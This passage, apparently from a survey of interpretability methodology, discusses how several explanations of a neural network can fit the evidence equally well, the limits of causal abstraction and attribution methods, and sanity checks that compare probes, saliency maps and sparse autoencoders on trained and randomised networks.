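Only the circuit with both units is right in every column.

An explanation can fail to be unique because of the evidence or because of the network. Underspecification means that the evidence is too limited to separate rival explanations, as with the translation neuron that might respond either to doctors or to males. Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own, as $A$ and $B$ are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates underspecification mainly with methods that look for patterns in recorded data, such as probes, SAEs and feature attribution, and overdetermination mainly with causal methods such as ablation and circuit discovery. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, though it isn't sharp,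 because the evidence about $A$ and $B$ was also limited until someone forced one of them to 1.

### Queries, candidates and error

The same paper offers a general way to set up such problems. It treats an explanation as a simplified model whose job is to answer questions about the network. A researcher makes three choices:

- a distribution of queries, $\mu$, which fixes the questions the explanation should answer and how much each one counts. "What would the output be if $A$ were 1?" is a query;
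- a class of admissible explanations, $\mathcal{E}$, such as all circuits or all linear probes;
- a measure of error, $D$, for comparing the explanation's answer with the true one.

The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\,\big].$$

Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs of interest, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation. The task is identifiable if exactly one member of $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest expected error, again up to differences declared irrelevant.

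In the toy network, $\mathcal{E}$ contains four circuits. If $\mu$ puts all its weight on the undisturbed network, three of them have zero error. If $\mu$ weights the three columns of the table equally, the errors are about 0.83 for the empty circuit, 0.17 each for $A$ only and $B$ only, and 0 for the pair, so only the pair has the lowest error.

Better statistics could not have broken the tie. If the researcher had tested the undisturbed network on a million inputs instead of a hundred, she would have become more certain that $A$ alone has zero error, and equally certain that $B$ alone does. A Bayesian who began with no preference between them would still have none. Larger samples and repeated runs reduce estimation error, and comparisons with random networks can expose explanations of mechanisms that don't exist. But the tie follows from the question she asked, so she has to ask a different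 one to break it.

One way to single out an explanation is to add queries, which is the main remedy for overdetermination. If at least one candidate answers every query perfectly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect candidates but never enlarge it. This requires more experiments, and in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates. The toy example was easy because its designers knew where the two pathways were.

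The other way is to narrow the class of explanations, which is the main remedy for underspecification. For instance, limiting a probe to simple classifiers makes it less likely that the probe has computed the property itself. But if the researcher leaves out every circuit containing $B$, $A$ alone is the unique explanation because of her assumption, not the evidence. According to the paper, such restrictions are acceptable if she reports them, and if a tie remains, she should report all the tied explanations, here "either unit suffices", rather than whichever one her software returned.

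### Matching a network to an algorithm

A circuit shows where in a network a computation happens, but researchers also want to know which algorithm the network uses. The usual standard for this is causal abstraction, a formal relation that holds when a simpler causal model correctly describes the network under matching interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

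Call the objects $a, b, c, d$ and let each be 0 or 1. A natural algorithm computes $S_1$ (does $a$ equal $b$?) and $S_2$ (does $c$ equal $d$?), then answers yes if $S_1$ and $S_2$ agree. In their hand-built network, the first layer has four units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, a-b), \quad h_2 = \max(0, b-a), \quad h_3 = \max(0, c-d), \quad h_4 = \max(0, d-c).$$

If $a = b$, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0; otherwise one of them is 1. Later layers combine the four units into an answer. The following procedure tests whether the network implements the algorithm.

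1. She proposes an alignment: $h_1$ and $h_2$ together stand for $S_1$, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ for $S_2$.
2. She picks a base input, say 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no.
3. She picks a source input, say 0, 1, 0, 0, whose first pair doesn't match. There $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$.
4. She runs the network on the base input again but with $h_1$ and $h_2$ copied from the source. This is activation patching.
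5. She makes the matching change to the algorithm, running it on the base input with $S_1$ copied from the source. Both comparisons are now "no", so they agree and the algorithm's answer becomes yes.
6. She checks whether the network's answer has become yes too.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the two agree. For $N$ swaps with base inputs $b_i$ and source inputs $s_i$,

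$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{network}(b_i, s_i) = \mathrm{algorithm}(b_i, s_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. In the framework above, IIA is one minus the expected error when the queries are swaps. It is a harder test than asking whether a circuit gives the right outputs, because the algorithm also has to be right about the intermediate steps. It would separate the circuits in the toy network, for example, since copying $A$ from a run with $X = 1$ amounts to forcing $A$ to 1.

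An algorithm's variables rarely match separate groups of neurons in a trained network. In earlier work on a network trained for this task, Geiger and others found no good alignment until they rotated the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to certain directions. Distributed alignment search automates this. It trains a reversible function, the alignment map, to convert activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of the coordinates, converts the result back and lets the network continue. Training adjusts the map until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

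### How much work the map can do

Most researchers use linear alignment maps, on the assumption that networks store information along directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit the test is empty: any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The theorem concerns swaps of values that real inputs can produce, as in IIA, and it has five assumptions:

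- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can;
- different inputs always give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer;
- the network performs the task correctly on every input.

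The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since each activation identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute whatever value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, the map has to convert the altered coordinates back into an activation. Every output can be produced by some activation, so the map can return one that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map itself carries out the algorithm, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network works.

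The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds almost surely for a transformer with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training can find one. The researchers tested this by training maps of increasing complexity. On the matching task, with a small three-layer network, linear maps scored well in the early layers and much worse in the third, while non-linear maps scored almost perfectly at every layer. Concluding that the network stores the comparisons in its early layers would therefore depend on the choice of map. The most complex maps scored above 80% even on a network with random weights.

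They repeated the test on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models never learn this task, and random models can't do it, yet non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on random models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these experimental results, because it assumes a network that performs the task. In one respect they are a more serious problem for the test than the theorem is, since the "discovered" algorithm performs a task that the network can't.

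The researchers first trained the maps on a million swaps and tested them on new sentences that used the same names. When they tested with different names, they could no longer align the algorithm with a random model. On the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map still scored fairly high. This suggests that the map for the random model had learned facts about particular names, while the map for the trained model used something in the model that worked for names in general. The experiment covers only one task and one size of model, but it separates a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't better than any other test in the paper.

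Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and connect it to an old philosophical debate, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. Geiger and colleagues keep a permissive definition of implementation but deny that every implementation explains something. They think a causal abstraction would be as good an explanation as possible for someone who cared only about one fixed behaviour of one fixed network. But people nearly always want to know what the network will do on untried inputs or after more training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices that switched to Turkish lira.

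They also remark that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with powerful reversible networks. That is true of one algorithm, in which the network supposedly copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. IIA stayed near 50% for that algorithm, although a map could memorise 1,000 training swaps. Training mostly succeeded for the other algorithms on the matching task and for the language models. Contrived maps can therefore be found in practice, and guarding against them requires testing on new kinds of input.

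Researchers therefore face the dilemma in the paper's title. Linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, but unrestricted maps can find an algorithm the network doesn't implement. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They lean towards linear maps because the scores for those maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, but they say they can't turn this intuition into an argument.

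Methods for learning features often recover a concept as a block of several coordinates without fixing the coordinates inside it. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider a representation divided into one block per concept. They prove that reversible coordinate changes within blocks, followed by a reordering of coordinates, preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks, and that any other reversible change breaks at least one.

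In their example of a harmful change, two binary coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each carry one concept. They are replaced with $y_1$, which is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and $y_2 = x_2$. This loses no information, but setting the first concept to 0 now requires copying $y_2$ into $y_1$, and reading that concept requires both coordinates, so neither represents it alone. In the theorem, the "differences declared irrelevant" are exactly differences in the coordinates within a block. The division into blocks still matters, and an unrestricted alignment map can mix blocks freely. The theorem takes the blocks and their concepts as given, so a researcher can't use it to check whether she has found the right ones.

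### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether few explanations pass when researchers consider only neurons and simple algorithms. It lists as many candidates as possible for networks small enough to allow it. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

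They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subnetwork alone and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates fitted the activations at every step. In the algorithm-first search, they started from logical formulas for XOR and looked for sets of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps with an IIA of 1.

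The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas, and both aligned perfectly with the network, in 159 different ways.

They then trained many more networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

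These totals include explanations that many people would not regard as rivals. For one XOR network, the paper prints the results in detail. Four formulas out of 56 aligned perfectly, and two of them were

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big),$$

where $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ "and", and $\vee$ "or". The formulas are equivalent by an elementary rule of logic, and they can use the same two neurons. One formula labels a neuron "not both" where the other labels it "both" and reverses the sign. This looks like one mechanism with two sets of labels.

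Ambiguity can also arise because the allowed explanations are too limited. In the same network, some readings treat a certain neuron as "not both inputs are on" and others as "neither input is on". The neuron's activation is highest when no input is on, lower when one is on and lowest when both are. The printed cut-off is −0.003 for the first reading and 0.321 for the second. The neuron seems to track how many inputs are on, but the search allowed only two-valued variables, so it had to split three levels into two. Allowing a three-valued variable would have removed this ambiguity, so narrowing the class of explanations is not always the right remedy.

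Some explanations differed by more than relabelling. The same formula could sit at different neurons, and different circuits each performed the whole computation, as $A$ and $B$ do in the toy network. The result is therefore still evidence that perfect scores on these tests don't single out one explanation, but the totals are a poor measure of how much the explanations conflict.

It's less clear what happens in large networks, where nobody can list all the candidates. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits by searching only its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 explanations if it has any. They concede that language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks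 should show why.

### What attribution scores leave open

The same feature attribution scores can fit models that behave in opposite ways. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem about this for attribution methods that are complete and linear, including the popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on some baseline. It is linear if adding two models together adds their scores. The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

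Under these conditions, someone who sees only the scores may be unable to do better than random guessing at questions about how the model behaves near the input. An invented example with a single feature shows the reason. A model rates loan applicants by income, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and a certain applicant has 1. She wants to know whether earning slightly more would raise her rating. Suppose one possible model is $f(x) = x$. A second model, $g$, rises from 0 to 2 as income goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily and reaches 1 at an income of 1. Completeness forces the same score on both:

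$$f(1) - f(0) = 1 = g(1) - g(0).$$

Yet a small rise in income helps her under $f$ and hurts her under $g$. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

Some attributions remain useful despite the theorem. A plain gradient, which isn't complete, measures how the output responds to a small change. SHAP scores still correctly divide up a difference from the baseline, as they are defined to do, but they can mislead a user who takes them as answers to a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then, where possible, running the model on suitable inputs to answer it. For the applicant's question, that means running the model once more with a slightly higher income.

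### Explanations that shorten a proof

All the tests so far run the network on only a sample of inputs or swaps, except where the network is tiny. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead scored an explanation by how much it helps shorten a proof that the model reaches a certain accuracy.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. Running such a model on every possible list would prove how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of the model. With four positions and 64 possible numbers, that takes $64^4$ runs, or about 16.8 million. An explanation can save most of this work. If the model attends mainly to the largest number and then copies it to the output, a proof can check these two facts from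 the weights without going through the lists one at a time. The proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a mistaken or incomplete explanation leads to a weak guarantee.

Using an explanation to prove a model's accuracy gives the explanation two scores, the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees.

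The standard also distinguishes a partial explanation of the toy network from a complete one, whereas $A$ alone got a perfect score on the ordinary circuit test. Suppose someone tries to prove that $Y = X$ using only the fact that $A$ copies $X$. When $X$ is 1, $A$ is 1, which is enough to make $Y$ equal 1. When $X$ is 0, the proof fails because the unexplained $B$ might switch the output on. If $X$ is 1 half the time, this explanation guarantees only 50% accuracy, while one that covers both units guarantees 100%.

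A proof doesn't necessarily single out one explanation, since two different explanations could lead to equally short proofs of the same bound. But an explanation can't score well merely because nobody tried the input that would have refuted it. The method is hard to scale because small leftover effects with no apparent pattern add up when the proof uses the worst case for each one, which Gross and colleagues identify as a main obstacle.

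### Whether uniqueness matters

Some researchers would say that none of this is a problem. Méloux and colleagues themselves present the pragmatic argument that if an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it may not matter that other explanations would work equally well. They point to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian. These posit different underlying quantities but give identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

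We can test this reply on the toy network. For predicting the output on ordinary inputs, "$A$ does it" is as good as the full explanation. It is also good enough for switching the output on, since forcing $A$ to 1 works. But suppose the output is harmful and a developer wants to remove it. The explanation has a perfect score, but if she relies on it and deletes only $A$, the behaviour continues because of $B$.

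The two formulations of mechanics agree about every experiment, so leaving the choice between them open does no harm. The comparison fails here because "$A$ does it" and "$B$ does it" agreed only about experiments that someone had already run. The pragmatic reply is right when the rival explanations agree on everything the user will rely on, because their remaining differences are then irrelevant to her. But she can't know that they agree if she stopped looking after finding one explanation that worked. So even a pragmatist has a reason to search for rivals and find out where their predictions differ.

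## Tests against random networks and random baselines

A method can produce an explanation of a network that has learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps, for example, matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. Such a result casts doubt on the method's other findings, because evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If a method finds equally good explanations in systems with and without a mechanism, finding one is no evidence that the mechanism exists. A researcher can check for this by applying the method in exactly the same way to a null model, which is a system known to lack the mechanism.

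### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested each of the thousands of small regions in the scan separately. With 10,000 regions and a 5% threshold, about 500 would look significant by chance. Statisticians have long had corrections for such multiple comparisons, and the study's point was that neuroscientists often didn't apply them.

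*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar demonstration with BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. At several layers, some of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. But no correction helps when an effect is much larger than chance and equally large in random networks, so the researcher also has to compare the trained network with random ones.

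### Ranking the trained network

The paper turns this comparison into a formal test. The researcher picks a measure of how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes its value $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the trained network. She then randomises the network $B$ times, runs the entire method afresh on each version, and records the values $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

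If the trained network were another random network, it would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in a ranking with $B$ random networks, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. This is the smallest possible p-value, about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. The test controls the false-positive rate for any $B$. Adding random networks only allows smaller p-values and makes smaller differences detectable.

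In an example with invented numbers, a probe on a trained network classifies 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, with 72% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the probe is almost 14 standard errors above chance. The same kind of probe is then trained on each of 20 random networks. Their average accuracy is 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and three of them reach 72% or more. The p-value against the random networks is therefore $4/21$, or about 0.19. An untrained network is enough, on average, to get 20 of the 22 points by which the original probe beat guessing.

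The paper's own sentiment experiment, which compared the real BERT with 100 random versions, had a similar result. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes can work on a random network because it still gives each word its own arbitrary but consistent pattern of activations, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random networks.

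The third experiment tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160M. This time the random versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Because the random versions varied so little, the last trained layers were about 25 standard deviations above them. So the model's layers add geographical information that a linear probe can read, but comparing the probe only with guessing would greatly overstate how much they add.

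### Heat maps from untrained networks

The best-known use of random networks in this field is a study of heat maps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which is also the source of the comparison with edge detectors that Morcos and Leavitt later cited. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing learned remained, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the second, they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of those labels but could only guess on new images. They reasoned that if a heat map stayed the same when diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

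The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from a late layer, changed substantially, and both methods passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. It is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives much cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed.

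Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. A bird remained visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised many layers. But each value in the maps also has a sign, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the label. When the researchers included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, and the digit's shape appears in the map whatever the gradient is.

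Later researchers accepted that a heat map should depend on the model but disputed what the test shows. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affected the results. In a picture containing only a digit, a correct map for a good network should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well highlight it too. The two maps would then match even if the method were sound. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would give. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso for the trained network but highlighted the two photographs equally for a random network.

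This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model entirely. But the method is still unreliable for ordinary photographs with one central object, because a user would see nearly the same map whether or not the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that when the tasks are well chosen, the test may be too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test as a ranking. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

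$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is close to zero, so the method gets an excellent score for "changing" when the weights change. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which may be part of why they did well. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients.

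They also point out that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. This is a good reason not to expect completely different maps from a partly random network. It explains less about the fully random network, whose lower layers are random too, and Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps didn't change even there. The test is still useful for catching a method that can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one on a given task, but the criticisms remove the justification for treating a bigger change in the maps as a sign of a better method.

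### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is itself a trained model, so it might succeed by learning the task from its labelled examples rather than by detecting something the network has already computed. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, which keeps the network unchanged and randomises the labels. For parts of speech, a control task assigns each word a fixed random class, so "dog" might always be class 7 and "run" always class 2. Because the classes are arbitrary, the network can't have computed them, and a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its class.

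Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a simple probe gets 95% on real parts of speech and 65% on random classes, while a more complex one gets 96% and 90%. The complex probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but its selectivity is only 6 points, compared with 30 for the simple probe, and most of its success could come from memorising words. In their experiments, linear probes were more selective than the multi-layer probes popular at the time, though even high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the information a probe finds.

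### Dictionaries from random transformers

SAEs aren't told which concepts to find, so they might seem less exposed to this problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each, some of which kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained models while replacing a word's embedding with fresh noise each time the word occurred.

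They used a common automated procedure to score 100 randomly chosen entries from each SAE's dictionary. A language model describes an entry, then uses only that description to predict whether the marked words in new passages activate the entry. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores showed much the same pattern. The random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained versions, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear gap, but the gap narrowed in the larger models.

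The descriptions for the random networks needn't be wrong. Most entries there respond to one word or a handful of words, and a description such as "the word *however*" is accurate and easy to check. What the score doesn't show is that the network computed anything. To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues looked at how an entry's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_i$ is the share of its activity that falls on token $i$, the entropy is

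$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

An entry that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Entropy alone doesn't measure abstractness, though, because it was also high in the noise control, where the entries had no consistent meaning. An entry is more interesting if it responds to many different words and a short description predicts which ones.

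Heap and colleagues suggest a reason why random networks give such tidy dictionaries. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sum of a few directions from a large set, $x = Dz$, where most of the numbers in $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is again a sum of a few directions, with the same $z$. An SAE could therefore find structure that came in with the text. Their simulations also suggest that random layers can make data sparser than it was, and they leave open which effect matters more. Chess may be an instructive contrast. Another group had found SAEs much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, and Heap and colleagues think this is because useful concepts in chess, unlike words, needn't be rare in the data.

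### Random parts inside the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model fully trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each entry is, and a decoder, which contains the entries' directions. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three baselines:

- in the frozen decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns;
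- in the frozen encoder, what triggers each entry stays random apart from a threshold, and the directions learn;
- in the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but the cosine similarity with their starting values must stay at 0.8 or above, which means within about 37 degrees.

In the main experiments, ordinary SAEs scored slightly higher than the best of these baselines on two tests and slightly lower on a third, so high scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found the model's real features. The experiments used layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 entries. To test interpretability, a language model described each entry and then predicted which of 100 passages would activate it, where half of the passages did. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the ordinary SAE 0.90. The probing test measured how well a single entry could identify a concept such as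 a review's sentiment, and the best baseline scored 0.69 and the ordinary SAE 0.72. To test causal editing, the researchers copied entries' values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checked whether the model would then place Paris in Japan while still having its people speak French. The best baseline scored 0.73 and the ordinary SAE 0.72.

Each of these headline figures comes from the best baseline for that measure, and no single baseline achieves them all. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK, a popular type of SAE.

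| | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder almost matches the ordinary SAE at probing but is much worse at editing, while the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. Guessing would score 0.50 at probing, so the frozen decoder gets about 87% of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing while using random directions. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of entries reached an interpretability score of 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines "match" ordinary SAEs, but in their own significance tests, across two models and three layers, ordinary SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training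 the whole SAE does help, but surprisingly little on the measures that people use to argue that the features are real.

The editing scores are hard to interpret outside the main setting. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, ordinary SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. The score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing should get about 0.5. One baseline on Llama scored 0.485 even though its reconstructions explained none of the variation in the activations. The scores in these settings may be close only because none of the SAEs could edit the model well.

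The baselines are only partly random. The language model is fully trained, and a frozen decoder is paired with a freely trained encoder, so an entry that detects expressions of time may be responding to something the model really represents. The soft-frozen directions can also change considerably, because a cosine limit of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length that training can change. The researchers partly address this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which leaves less than 10%. Editing scores then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and probing scores from 0.66 to 0.64. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that these scores can show that the learned directions are the model's own features. They don't show that ordinary SAEs fail to find such features, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

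Their other experiment bears on that question more directly, because they made the data themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They gave four types of SAE the right dictionary size and number of active entries, and counted a direction as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200.

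In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions. The other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. TopK allows exactly the same number of active entries for every input, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's result shows that the task was possible, so the other types failed because of how they learned, not because of the data. But TopK didn't keep this advantage on the real model, where its frozen versions again performed nearly as well as the ordinary one.

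SAEs trained on little data can also score well even when few of their features are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens. But in one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, just 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close counterpart in the reference, compared with 29% for 50 million. Interpretability scores didn't consistently improve with more data, and in several settings they got worse.

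### Measures that barely react to wrong labels

If random and trained systems get similar scores, the scoring measure may be flawed. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a neuron. They damaged correct labels and checked whether the scores fell.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain the idea with a neuron that responds to pets. Given six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron is active on the first three. One measure is the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the label. This is what precision meant for the lying unit, but they call it recall because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Both "pet" and "animal" score 1, so this measure can't detect a label that is too broad. The reverse measure is the share of pictures fitting the label that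 activate the neuron. "Pet", "dog" and "cat" all score 1, so it can't detect a label that is too narrow. Intersection over union divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either. It gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal".

The general tests change labels at random. The missing labels test deletes half of the positive labels, and the extra labels test adds enough false ones to double their number. Each measure runs from 0 to 1 and passes if its score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, in real vision and language models as well as in simulations. This requirement is lenient, but only five of the 18 measures clearly met it: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

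Most of the failures came from rare concepts. Suppose 10 inputs out of 10,000 contain a concept, and a neuron is active on exactly those 10. Deleting half of the concept's labels lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, because the labels on the other 9,995 inputs still match the neuron's activity, but it lowers intersection over union from 1 to 0.5. Adding 10 false labels instead lowers balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on active and inactive inputs, only to about 0.9995.

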